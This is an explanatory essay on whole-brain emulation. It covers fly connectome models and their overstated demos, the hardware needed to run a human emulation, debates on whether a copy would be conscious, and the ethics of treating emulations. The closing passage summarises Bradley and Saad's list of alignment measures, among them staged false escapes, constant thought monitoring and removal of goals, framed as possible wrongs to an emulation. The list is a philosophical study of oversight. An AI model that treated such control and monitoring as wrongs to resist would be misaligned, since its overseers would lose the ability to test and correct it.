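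The researchers then tested the model on living flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause movement, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 of them caused some movement. The model's predictions were therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types had any effect, so guessing "no effect" for every type would have been 87% accurate.

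Overall, 91% of the model's 164 testable predictions were correct. Without the 106 in that screen, 84% were correct, which is a better guide to how well the model works.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, but only partly when the fly also tasted strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both parts. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect to the same cell, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. Based on those counts alone, both groups would be expected to excite the cell. The model predicted that only the first would do so strongly, and recordings from living flies agreed. The second group may have a weaker effect because it also excites three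 neurons that inhibit the cell.

The model got a cell type called Phantom wrong, probably because Phantom works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Neurons in the model don't fire without stimulation, so Phantom has no activity to inhibit. The model also failed to predict the importance of Usnea, a cell type that seems to rely on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. The model doesn't account for hunger either, and it cannot learn.

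Shiu and colleagues have shown that a fly's wiring, together with whether each connection excites or inhibits, predicts a good deal about two short reflexes. Asterisk's essay says that their model isn't really a simulation of a fly, and notes that Shiu never presented it as one.

### A fly with a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, connected this model to a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fly. In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean off imaginary dust, and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days after the announcement, explains where each part came from:

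| Part of the virtual fly | Source |
|---|---|
| Brain | The model by Shiu and colleagues, with wiring from the connectome |
| Vision | The network by Lappalainen and colleagues, which combines a connectome with training |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, an existing physics model with 87 joints, shaped from an X-ray scan of a fly |
| Leg movements | Existing controllers, slightly modified, that other researchers had trained to imitate walking flies |
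| Links between brain and body | Chosen by hand |

Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes information from the body to the brain and back. If the virtual fly's legs touch something sweet, the program excites the brain's taste neurons. It then reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain. DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, another neuron controls forward speed, and MN9 controls feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 such descending neurons. Eon Systems compares using so few to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

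The connectome helps determine when this fly turns, grooms or eats, while separate software controls how it moves its legs. Its eyes are connected to the brain model, but the company calls their activity "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. The company also warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone can produce the full range of a fly's behaviour.

The announcement was much less careful. Andregg wrote that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy", but this figure does not measure how closely the virtual fly's behaviour matches a real fly's. Shiu and colleagues reported the same figure in 2024 for the brain model without a body, and most of the predictions behind it were about whether activating a type of neuron would move the proboscis.

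Other neuroscientists were sceptical. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Bing Brunton's team at the University of Washington illustrated this by connecting a worm's connectome to a fly's body through an artificial network, the only part of the system that learned. They trained it to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the resulting "digital sphinx" walked realistically.

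The sphinx shows that realistic walking is not evidence of a realistic brain. It bears less directly on Eon's claims about feeding and grooming, because the model had already made correct predictions about those behaviors in living flies. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, while the company says its walking controllers learned by imitation. Both may describe the same method, because reinforcement learning can reward a network for imitating recorded movements. Either way, Eon could answer much of the criticism by running the same body with scrambled wiring, but it doesn't mention such a test in its technical account.

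Shiu largely accepted the criticism, agreeing that this was not a full copy of a fly and suggesting the terms "digital twin" or "embodied model".

There is some evidence that real wiring helps a network control a body. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a whole fly connectome as the structure of a network and trained it to move a virtual fly. The network needed less training than the other kinds they tried. That might be useful to engineers, but a network can learn quickly with a fly's wiring without using that wiring as a fly does.

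### Flies playing Doom

The connectome of the male fly's whole central nervous system attracted much more public attention in September 2026. Within two weeks, hobbyists had connected it to several video games. On 5 September Evan Sinclair Smith, a computer science student at Georgia Tech, showed a fly in Minecraft. Events in the game stimulate the model, and the resulting activity influences whether the fly flies, grooms or looks for food, according to Huxiu's *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026).

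In the Doom version, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and the program translates neural activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells to discourage whatever the network just did. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) also describes a version of Super Mario 64 in which Mario jumps and keeps bumping into walls. Other people had the fly park a car, slice kebab meat and trade Bitcoin.

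In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026), who writes about neuroscience and AI, looked at the code for the demonstrations where it was available. Mineault enjoyed the demonstrations but found that most don't show a complete loop from sensing to acting. In a complete loop, signals from the animal's senses would travel through the connectome and determine how it moves, and its movements would change what it senses next.

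There are several ways to get an impressive video without accurately emulating a fly's brain. The fly version of Beat Saber, a game about hitting blocks in time to music, was overtrained on one track and doesn't work on others, according to its developer. It makes little use of what it sees, so it has mostly memorised a routine. Other projects train a flexible network on top of the connectome, and that network can learn to play from almost any activity in the connectome, as in the digital sphinx. Some adjust the strengths of the connectome's connections until it plays well, which keeps the fly's wiring diagram but not its synaptic strengths.

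Viewers could learn more from these projects if the developers played a new song, blocked the fly's view or swapped in scrambled wiring. Performance should change if the connectome produces the behaviour. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* mentions a 2026 benchmark by Cho that includes scrambled wiring in its tests of behaviour, so developers no longer have to design this control themselves.

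Mineault expects the new connectome to be useful for more serious work. It includes the nerve cord, through which the brain controls the legs and wings, so researchers could replace some of the hand-made links in a model like Eon's with real wiring. They would still need to know how strongly each motor neuron pulls on its muscle. Getting a complete loop to work with an intact connectome remains, in Mineault's words, "a research-grade problem".

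### From a fly to a person

A fly model that passed all five tests and beat scrambled wiring in a fair comparison would show that researchers can turn a dead brain into a working model, and that for at least one animal they can leave out the finest details. It would also greatly weaken the argument from the worm.

But the fly is an easier case, partly because different flies' brains are wired very similarly. Mineault notes this similarity, and adds that a fly's wiring sets much of what a mammal's cortex has to learn. According to Machine Learning for Science (2024), Lappalainen and colleagues could check their vision model against recordings from many different flies. They needed only a model of a typical fly for this, whereas the alignment claim would require more than a model of a typical human.

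Researchers can also test a fly model against thousands of flies, but they could compare a human copy with only one person, who would be dead after the scan. They could hold back some recordings, letters and personality tests from before the scan to see whether the copy matched them, and ask the person's friends about the likeness. These checks would probably catch a copy with the wrong memories or a very different temperament.

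Rare mistakes would be much harder to rule out. Suppose a copy makes a terrible decision, one the original would never have made, in 1 of every 1,000 serious situations. It would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 such situations without a mistake (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). Testers could put the copy through 3,000 simulated crises, but nobody would know how the original would have handled most of them.

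Errors in the update rules would show up in changes over many years, which are the hardest to check. People change as they age, and they change more if they lose their body, their job and most of their normal life. If a copy became less patient over ten years, its testers could not tell whether the original would have done the same.

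## Running a human-scale emulation

A project with a complete scan, the right equations and a model that had passed its tests would still need a computer able to run the model. The computer must do enough arithmetic, hold the state of every synapse in fast memory, and carry signals between chips before the receiving neurons need them. In 2008 arithmetic looked like the main obstacle. Memory and communication are now harder problems because processors have improved much faster than either.

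Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while the speed at which chips read from memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed at which they exchange data 1.4-fold. Over ten years, these rates compound to about 240-fold, 10-fold and 5-fold. Engineers call this growing gap the "memory wall".

### Estimates from 2008 and since

The table compares some of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for running a human brain in real time with two recent ones. The sixth row comes from Schons, and the last comes from the data behind the report by Zanichelli and colleagues.

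| Model of a human brain | Operations a second | Memory (petabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, level 3: average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 0.05 |
| 2008, level 4: firing neurons and changing synapses | 10^18 | 8 |
| 2008, level 5: plus voltages and ion channels | 10^22 | 10 |
| 2008, level 6: plus chemical concentrations | 10^25 | 1,000 |
| 2008, level 9: plus proteins and where they sit | 10^30 | 1,000,000 |
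| Recent, simplest firing neurons | about 10^19 | 1–3 |
| Recent, five compartments per neuron | 1.4 × 10^19 | 2.7 |

The five-compartment model includes ion channels, as level 5 does, but needs only about 1/700 as much arithmetic, mainly because Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for about 10,000 compartments per neuron. Their figure for level 4 seems to be ten times too low, since they assume 10^15 connections, 10 operations per connection and 1,000 steps a second, which gives 10^19 operations a second. Neither recent model includes long-term learning, and their figures leave out the computing needed to fit the models to data.

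Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated that a $1 million computer would reach 10^18 operations a second in 2019 if supercomputers kept improving at the same rate, or in 2042 on the slower trend for ordinary computers. The supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.7 × 10^18, but machines like it typically cost around $600 million, so the faster trend didn't hold.

### Counting the chips

In the five-compartment model, the program updates each of 170 trillion synapses every 0.1 milliseconds, and the synapses account for 98% of the arithmetic. The model needs 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second. An Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for AI, can do 67 trillion ordinary operations a second, so matching that rate would take about 209,000 chips.

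Published figures for AI clusters make a human-scale emulation look easier to run than it is. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the 100,000 H100s in the Colossus cluster could in theory do 10^20 operations a second, or 10^15 per chip. H100s reach that speed only when they multiply dense grids of numbers, as AI models do, and the brain's connections are sparse and irregular. Schons's estimate that 20,000 GPUs could run a human brain with the simplest neurons has the same weakness, because each chip would have to do about 5 × 10^14 operations a second.

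Reading from memory is a much bigger problem than arithmetic. If each synapse has 16 bytes of data and the program reads all of it 10,000 times a second, the chips must read 27 exabytes (27 billion gigabytes) every second. An H100 reads about 3 terabytes a second, so this would take about nine million of them.

Nearly all of that reading is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second on average, so in most steps no spike reaches a given synapse. Between spikes, each of the synapse's variables drifts exponentially back towards its resting value. The program can therefore ignore the synapse until a spike arrives, then work out how far the variables have drifted in a single calculation, a method called event-driven simulation. An update takes about 100 operations, so if neurons fire once a second, the synapses need only 1.7 × 10^16 operations a second. The neurons still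 need 3 × 10^17 because they change continuously. The total is about 3.2 × 10^17, which 4,800 H100s could handle, though overheads might triple that.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected event-driven simulation to be no faster than updating everything at fixed steps, which is right for neurons but not for synapses. A neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, gets 10,000 spikes a second, so updating it at every spike takes as much work as updating it every 0.1 milliseconds. But each synapse receives only one of those spikes, so updating synapses only when necessary saves a lot of work. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the saving shrinks when neurons fire more often.

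The computer still has to store every synapse, active or not. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. An emulation that learns would also need a record of each synapse's recent activity, which could double the total, although storing some numbers less precisely would offset part of the increase. The emulation would therefore need roughly 3 to 5 petabytes, or between 37,500 and 62,500 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of fast memory each.

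A cluster of 40,000 chips would hold 3.2 petabytes, just enough for the low end of the range. Programmers would have to shrink the data by a factor of two to three to fit it on 20,000 chips, and by a factor of four to six to fit it on 10,000. They could do this by deleting the weakest synapses, but nobody has shown that a realistic brain model would still work afterwards. Each deletion would have a tiny effect, but a neuron may have thousands of weak inputs, and the combined effect of deleting them could matter.

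El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. So, on paper, at least one existing computer has enough memory and processing power to run an emulation at this level of detail, if its chips could exchange signals quickly enough.

### Cost and speed

If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. Hiring a professional at $200 an hour would cost 1/200 as much. Hanson argues that lenders would pay to train copies for new trades. This assumes that a copy can earn more than it costs to run, which would be true in almost no trade at these prices.

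Running the emulation faster than real time would make each hour of its work cheaper. The chips must finish simulating one 0.1-millisecond step before starting the next, so an emulation running N times faster than a person has 100/N microseconds for each step. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons, and each neuron needs about 345 operations per step. An H100 can do about 130 trillion operations a second at reduced precision, so it would take about 11 microseconds to update its neurons at each step.

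At five times real time, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for synapses and messages after the neuron updates. At ten times, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short for the chips to finish updating the neurons. This design is therefore limited to roughly five times real time, which would bring the cost down to $8,000 for each hour the emulation experiences. The limit would be much lower if neurons needed hundreds of compartments, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider possible. With 500 compartments instead of five, updating the neurons would take 1.1 milliseconds per step, and the emulation would think about eleven times more slowly than a person.

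Early proponents often had much higher speeds in mind, such as the thousandfold speed-up in Salamon's example. At that speed, each step would last a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels only 30 metres. Even a hundredfold speed-up would leave one microsecond per step. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. Sandberg and Bostrom, by contrast, expected early emulations to run close to real time.

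Messages don't always have to arrive within one step, because signals in the brain also take time to travel. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, the average message isn't due until about 76 steps after the neuron fires, so the computer can send it while doing other work. This makes communication less of a limit, but the arithmetic still takes 11 microseconds.

Using more chips would shorten the running time, but it would cost more and require more messages between chips. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's layout by keeping memory close to the circuits that use it, might do better. Intel's Hala Point system has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these systems would have enough neurons for a human brain, but storing all its synapses would take more than 1,300.

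Simpler neuron models need less computation, which could let an emulation run faster. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a comparison in which a basic Hodgkin–Huxley neuron takes 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, while a simplified model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and reproduces about as many firing patterns. Nobody knows whether a person's memories and character would survive that simplification. Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) reports that single human neurons can do more complex computations than those of other mammals, a finding based on computer models and AI tools. If so, a simplification that works for mouse neurons might not work for human ones.

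### The largest runs so far

For two decades, computers have been able to run models with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2005, Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors, which took 50 days per second of simulated brain activity. The program saved memory by generating each connection from a formula as needed, which Sandberg and Bostrom say made the model "rather ill suited for brain emulation". A person's neural connections depend partly on their experiences, so no short formula could generate them.

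The best-known recent run, from Fudan University in Shanghai, simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*). One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired about 7 times a second and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time is the slowest result. Schons says the run covered about five minutes of brain activity and was slow mainly because of communication between GPUs.

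Lu and colleagues inferred the wiring from MRI scans of one of the researchers. They divided the brain into blocks three millimetres across, and a typical block of cortex held more than 800,000 model neurons. The scans show roughly which blocks connect, but not which way signals travel between them. The program assigned connections between individual neurons at random, within limits set by the scans and general anatomy. The model neurons averaged at most about 1,000 inputs each, whereas real neurons can have 10,000. The model had no synaptic delays and couldn't learn.

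Lu and colleagues adjusted the model until its simulated MRI signal matched the real one at rest, with an average correlation of 0.93. They also used it to predict how the scanned researcher had rated 30 pictures, and its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.575. For this test, they worked out the input to the model's visual area from scans of the researcher's own brain during the task, and the model never received the pictures themselves.

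The researchers fitted the model using a version with only 200 million neurons, and report that much larger networks could produce highly consistent signals. MRI is evidently too coarse to show whether the other 85.8 billion neurons behave as that person's neurons do. The run seriously tested whether software can coordinate 14,000 GPUs, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a computer can run a mind, because the model contained none of the person's synapses and therefore none of the memories stored in them.

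In September 2026 Feng and colleagues reported a larger run, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes. It averaged 24 quadrillion operations a second, about 1% of those nodes' peak, which illustrates how little arithmetic now limits such programs. The average message was 357 bytes long, while network links work efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes. Software that bundles messages and sends them early made the program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast.

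The model still has random wiring and synapses that never change. Feng and colleagues left out learning because too little is known about its rules to set them for a whole brain. Like Izhikevich's program, theirs can regenerate synapses instead of storing them, which cut memory use to 22% of the usual amount in a smaller test. An emulation couldn't do this and would have to store its synapses. The nodes have about 10.6 petabytes of memory in total, which is probably enough for a real brain's synapses, although nearly 90% of that memory is the slower kind.

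Futurism reports that researchers in Germany have shown that the supercomputer JUPITER could run a network the size of the human cerebral cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Markus Diesmann, who works on the project, says large networks can do things that small ones can't. That is a good reason to build one for research, but its size alone wouldn't make it behave like a person.

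More detailed models are still much smaller. In 2025 a team simulated the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* reports that the model had nearly 10 million biophysically realistic neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, out of a total that Dueweke of the Allen Institute puts at 158,976. The team now wants to simulate the entire mouse brain. Schons estimates that about 20 modern GPUs could run a whole mouse brain with the simplest neurons, so realistic neurons take far more computation. A human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons as the Fugaku model.

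### A body and somewhere to live

An emulation also needs something to sense and a way to act. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate simulated body, which gives the brain enough of the right signals to function, from a convincing one, which feels like the original body. They make the same distinction for the environment. An adequate environment could be little more than a video game, but they think a person might find it confining, so long-term wellbeing might require a convincing one.

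The simulated body and its surroundings need little computing compared with the brain. In 2008, an ordinary workstation could already run a body model with 200 bones and more than 300 ways to move. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate about 100 trillion operations a second for a body with realistic soft muscles, up to 16 trillion for the sound in a small room, and between 500 and 1,000 trillion for realistic images. Even at the highest estimates, fewer than 20 H100s could do all of this. Touch needs updates about a thousand times a second, and eating may need an especially detailed model of the mouth, because taste also depends on smell and texture. If the emulation runs five times faster than a person, the simulated world has to run five times faster too. A robot body or a conversation with an ordinary person would hold the emulation to normal speed.

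It is harder to say how closely the body must match the original, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe a dispute about this. One side argues that the body matters because people tune their movements to the length and weight of their own limbs, partly through changes in the spinal cord, and because hormones from the body affect mood and motivation. The other side argues that people can lose limbs or rely on artificial ears and still be themselves. The second view seems more persuasive for memory and identity, but it assumes that the brain can adapt. Sandberg and Bostrom expect new emulations to need time to learn to use unfamiliar bodies, and an emulation with frozen synapses couldn't learn this. It might need a much closer copy of its old body, including the spinal cord, just to walk or speak normally.

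### Compressing an emulation

Once an emulation was working, its builders could try to train a smaller, cheaper neural network to imitate it, a technique called distillation. They would run the emulation in many situations, record what its neurons did, and adjust the smaller network until it produced the same results. Nobody knows whether a person can be compressed to the 10^15 operations a second that Sandberg and Bostrom give for level 3, but if so, and if the network fitted in memory, 15 H100s could run it for about $30 an hour.

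A network trained only on the emulation's behaviour would be a simulation in the strict sense, like the language model trained on a diary. Its training data would be far better, since its builders could record every neuron and replay the same moment with small changes, but it would have the same weakness in unfamiliar situations.

Compressing one region at a time would be safer. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons, so a replacement that needs little compute could cut the arithmetic per step from 11 microseconds to about 2 and let the emulation run considerably faster. The builders could keep the full emulation, which would be a better standard than the records used to test it, and check each replacement against it by silencing the same neurons in both versions and comparing the results.

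A project that starts with a learned model doesn't have this option. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Such a model might be useful for medicine, but researchers would have no full emulation to compare it with.

Even with a full emulation for comparison, checking a compressed version for slow changes in beliefs and character would be expensive. Running the full emulation through one year of life would cost about $350 million at normal speed, or $70 million at five times normal speed, and a year may be too short for the compressed version to drift noticeably from the full one.

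## Judging whether the copy is conscious, and whether that matters

Builders running a copy of a lawyer's brain could check the contracts it drafted, but they would have no instrument for detecting whether it was conscious while drafting them. According to the scan-then-run argument, they don't need one to build AGI, because if the copy's neurons respond as the lawyer's did, its contracts will be as good as the lawyer's, and a client can use them whether or not the copy is conscious.

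Sandberg and Bostrom list social roles (6a) separately from conscious experience (6b) in their levels of success. They also think that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence that minds can exist in different materials. That seems too generous, because an accurate copy of a person will reproduce whatever happens in that person's brain when they say "I'm conscious", so the copy will say it too, whether or not it is conscious.

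### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known argument that a faithful copy would be conscious comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. As Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, admits, nobody knows how silicon could be conscious. But nobody knows how neurons can be conscious either, so our ignorance doesn't favour brains. Chalmers then imagines tiny machines that each study one neuron until they can reproduce its response to any input, and then take its place. The argument goes like this:

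1. Each machine affects its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so the person behaves as before and still claims to be conscious.
2. By the time every neuron has gone, consciousness has either vanished suddenly, faded away over many replacements, or stayed throughout.
3. Sudden loss is implausible. If swapping one part switched consciousness off, the machines could swap that part in ten smaller pieces, then divide those pieces again. Either the loss turns out to be gradual, or one tiny component makes all the difference between rich experience and none.
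4. Fading is also implausible. Halfway through, the person might see only in black and white, yet describe vivid colours, believe the description and notice nothing wrong.
5. So consciousness most likely stays, and the fully replaced brain is conscious.

Critics have attacked several of these steps, but the argument depends most on the fourth, which assumes that a rational person whose brain is working properly couldn't be so badly wrong about their own experience. *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2024) reports Ned Block's objection that this person's brain isn't working properly, because their ability to observe their own experience is misfiring. Chalmers says the brain works as well as the original, since every part does the same job. Block replies that this assumes what Chalmers needs to prove, that only the jobs matter. Block seems right, though Mogensen still finds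 the halfway case bizarre and wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired Chalmers's argument.

Mogensen's own objection is that the second step leaves out a possibility. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and the pattern is an experience only when brain tissue produces it. As silicon replaces neurons, the pattern stays the same but less and less clearly counts as brain activity. Partway through, there is no definite answer to whether the person still has the original vivid experience, but they definitely don't have a duller one. So on this view, the person never sees grey while describing red, and replacing a single neuron never ends their consciousness.

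This response requires that borderline cases of consciousness be possible, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. It also requires experiences to be brain-wide patterns, which Mogensen considers the response's greatest weakness.

Mogensen also mentions Cao's doubts about whether a silicon part could do everything a neuron does for the living cells around it. These doubts count against the thought experiment more than against emulation itself, because a project that copies a whole brain at once doesn't need to connect silicon to living tissue.

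Chalmers's argument makes a reasonable case for consciousness in a very accurate copy, but it gives no reason to think that a small network trained to imitate an emulation would feel anything, because the network's internal organisation would be different. Builders who compressed a copy in this way to save money might therefore lose the lawyer's experiences while keeping the skills, and their tests of its work wouldn't reveal the loss.

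### Why the computer might matter

According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes the theory as about "what the physical system can do to itself". A number called Φ (phi) measures how much the whole system constrains its own past and future states, beyond what its parts do separately.

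If groups of parts overlap, only the one with the highest Φ counts as conscious. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, give an example in which five small groups, each with a Φ of 0.19, are linked into a larger system with a Φ of 0.03. On this theory, each small group has a very simple consciousness but the whole has none, and for the same reason two people talking don't form a third mind.

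Under integrated information theory, whether an emulation is conscious depends on the computer's physical transistors, not on the neurons it simulates. Each transistor connects to only a few others, so Tononi and Koch suspect that the computer would count as many tiny systems, each with very low Φ. It would then have almost no consciousness, even if it simulated every synapse in detail. They compare this to a simulation of a giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer.

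Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to pairs of small systems made of on/off units. In each pair, one system was a basic computer that perfectly simulated the other. They found that two systems can do exactly the same thing without having the same experience, whatever the simulated system does.

The theory doesn't rule out conscious machines. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious as we are if its physical causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. Builders could therefore run the same scan on two kinds of hardware and get the same behaviour from both, but create a conscious person on only one.

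Functionalists, who think consciousness depends on how a system is organised and not on its material, can answer with a version of the replacement story. First the machines replace each neuron with a separate chip, wired as the neuron was. Then they move the work of each chip to an ordinary computer, connected by radio. If integrated information theory is right, the person loses nearly all consciousness during the move while continuing to talk normally.

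Tononi and Koch would probably accept this result, since they already hold that a network with no feedback loops, which has a Φ of zero, could match a person's behaviour for a limited time and be a "perfect" zombie. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws the same conclusion about any behaviour that a network with feedback can produce.

But this makes the theory hard to test on emulations. Scientists mostly learn whether someone is conscious from what the person says and does, for example before and after an anaesthetic. That method can't distinguish between two systems that always behave identically. In brains, high Φ and the right functional organisation occur together, so evidence from brains doesn't show which one matters. Tononi and Koch reply that scientists often test a theory where they can and then extrapolate to harder cases. That is fair, but functionalists can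 extrapolate from the same evidence to the opposite conclusion.

### Simulating and causing

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle distinguished simulating a process from reproducing it. He thought that brains cause minds through their biology, and that a program modelling this process doesn't cause a mind, just as a program simulating a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet.

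Searle also considered a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man doing the same job by opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

Chalmers replies that whether a simulation is the real thing depends on what it simulates. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, because wetness depends on what something is made of, but a simulated computer is a computer, because being one depends on how the parts are organised. Because of the replacement argument, Chalmers thinks consciousness also depends on organisation.

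This is a good answer to the rainstorm and the simulated star, since both examples rely on consciousness being like wetness or mass. It is a weaker answer to the water pipes, which most people find very hard to imagine feeling anything. But we know that a brain feels things, even though it is also hard to see how a kilogram and a half of tissue could.

Searle's argument leaves the copy's usefulness alone. A simulated calculation gives a real answer, and a simulated lawyer would produce a real contract.

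### Feelings and motivation

In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) asks whether copying a connectome would be enough to copy a mind. The paper is sceptical about emulation, but doesn't argue that a computer can't be conscious. It compares three kinds of theory. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about it. Global workspace theory holds that it is conscious when many other mental processes, such as speech and reasoning, can use it. A copy could meet either condition. Biological theories hold that consciousness needs a brain's particular electrical and chemical machinery.

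Some support for biological theories comes from an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. They can name only three or four letters when asked for as many as possible. But if a signal picks out one row just after the letters disappear, they can name three or four from whichever row it picks. Block concludes that people consciously see all twelve letters, so being conscious can't be the same as being available for report. This counts against some functionalist theories, but not much against emulation, because a faithful copy would include whatever in the brain holds the other letters.

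Mandelbaum's main objection is that a connectome leaves out neuromodulators and hormones, which can make someone calm, excited or aggressive without changing any wiring. Supporters of emulation must then either accept a biological theory or become "subneural functionalists", who think the details that matter are smaller than a neuron. Mandelbaum thinks the second choice would put emulation much further off, because builders would need far more data.

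That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to emulate a brain from its wiring diagram alone, but Sandberg and Bostrom already allow for it by including neuromodulation from level 5 down. Mandelbaum also thinks the second choice undermines the hope of copying a brain without understanding it, but the extra chemicals are mostly more parts to measure and model.

Mandelbaum also challenges the claim that AGI by this route needs no consciousness. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. If the copy feels nothing, it may want nothing, and then it won't do anything on its own. It might not have beliefs either, since many philosophers think beliefs can't exist without desires. Uploads would then be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to control.

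The objection that a copy without feelings would have no desire to act seems wrong for an accurate copy. Whatever gets a lawyer to start work in the morning does so by making neurons fire, so a copy with the same firing will start work too, whether or not its inner state counts as a desire. If feelings affect the neurons in some way that the model misses, the copy will behave wrongly and testers can notice. The objection is much stronger against a copy without dopamine, which might well do nothing.

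### Whether the question can wait

Even a project that only aims to build a capable machine has to consider whether its copies are conscious, because the answer affects what it may do to them. It would have to run many copies before it had a useful one. If a copy is conscious and testers put it through 3,000 simulated crises, someone has lived through all of them. Resetting that copy erases part of someone's life, and deleting it may be killing. Hanson predicts that most early copies would go mad, which suggests that they might be in severe distress.

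*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) uses "moral patient" for anything that matters morally for its own sake. Consciousness may be enough to qualify, but sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad, is a less controversial test.

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that two beings can deserve different treatment only if they differ in some relevant way. Some possible AIs do not differ from people in any relevant way, so those AIs deserve similar consideration. An accurate emulation is probably the best candidate for such an AI, because it differs from a person in little besides its material. Searle would answer that the material is a relevant difference, and Tononi would say the same of its physical causal structure.

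McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that both the biological and the functional camps overestimate what the evidence shows, and that agnosticism is the only justifiable position. If so, waiting for scientists to settle the question makes little sense, and the builders will probably have to decide how to treat their copies without knowing whether they are conscious.

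Researchers would have to decide whether emulated animals matter morally before they faced the same decision about emulated people. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg recalls switching off an office computer one evening and realising that this also deleted a neural network. He saw little to worry about because the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria on the floor, but he thought a sufficiently complex one might be worth caring about.

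*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a "principle of analogy", under which people judge the treatment of a virtual animal as they would the same treatment of a real one. *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (Sandberg, 2015) suggests that an experiment too painful for a living animal may also be too painful for its emulation. Since nobody can know, it is better to be cautious.

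This rule is sensible for an accurate emulation of a mouse, but most of the emulations a project builds along the way would be inaccurate. The fly model by Shiu and colleagues has no activity until someone stimulates it, and it can't learn, so treating it like a living fly seems excessive. But a badly wired mouse emulation might be in constant pain without behaving like a mouse in pain. Comparison with the living animal is least useful for failed copies, which could be the ones that suffer most.

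### Making an emulation safe without mistreating it

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that the usual ways of making an AI safe would be terrible things to do to a person. Their main example is Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma is incoherent at first, and the company adjusts the model by trial and error until it can think clearly. Then the safety work begins. Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the company may wrong Emma:

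| Possible wrong | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Creation | Makes Emma to be useful, while foreseeing the harm involved |
| Destruction | Deletes many unwanted versions |
| Suffering | Uses stress and fear in training, and bereavement in tests |
| Deception | Stages false escapes to see what Emma would do |
| Brainwashing | Removes beliefs and goals that it doesn't want Emma to have |
| Surveillance | Monitors Emma's thoughts and behaviour all the time |
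| Exploitation | Sells Emma's work without fair pay or free consent |
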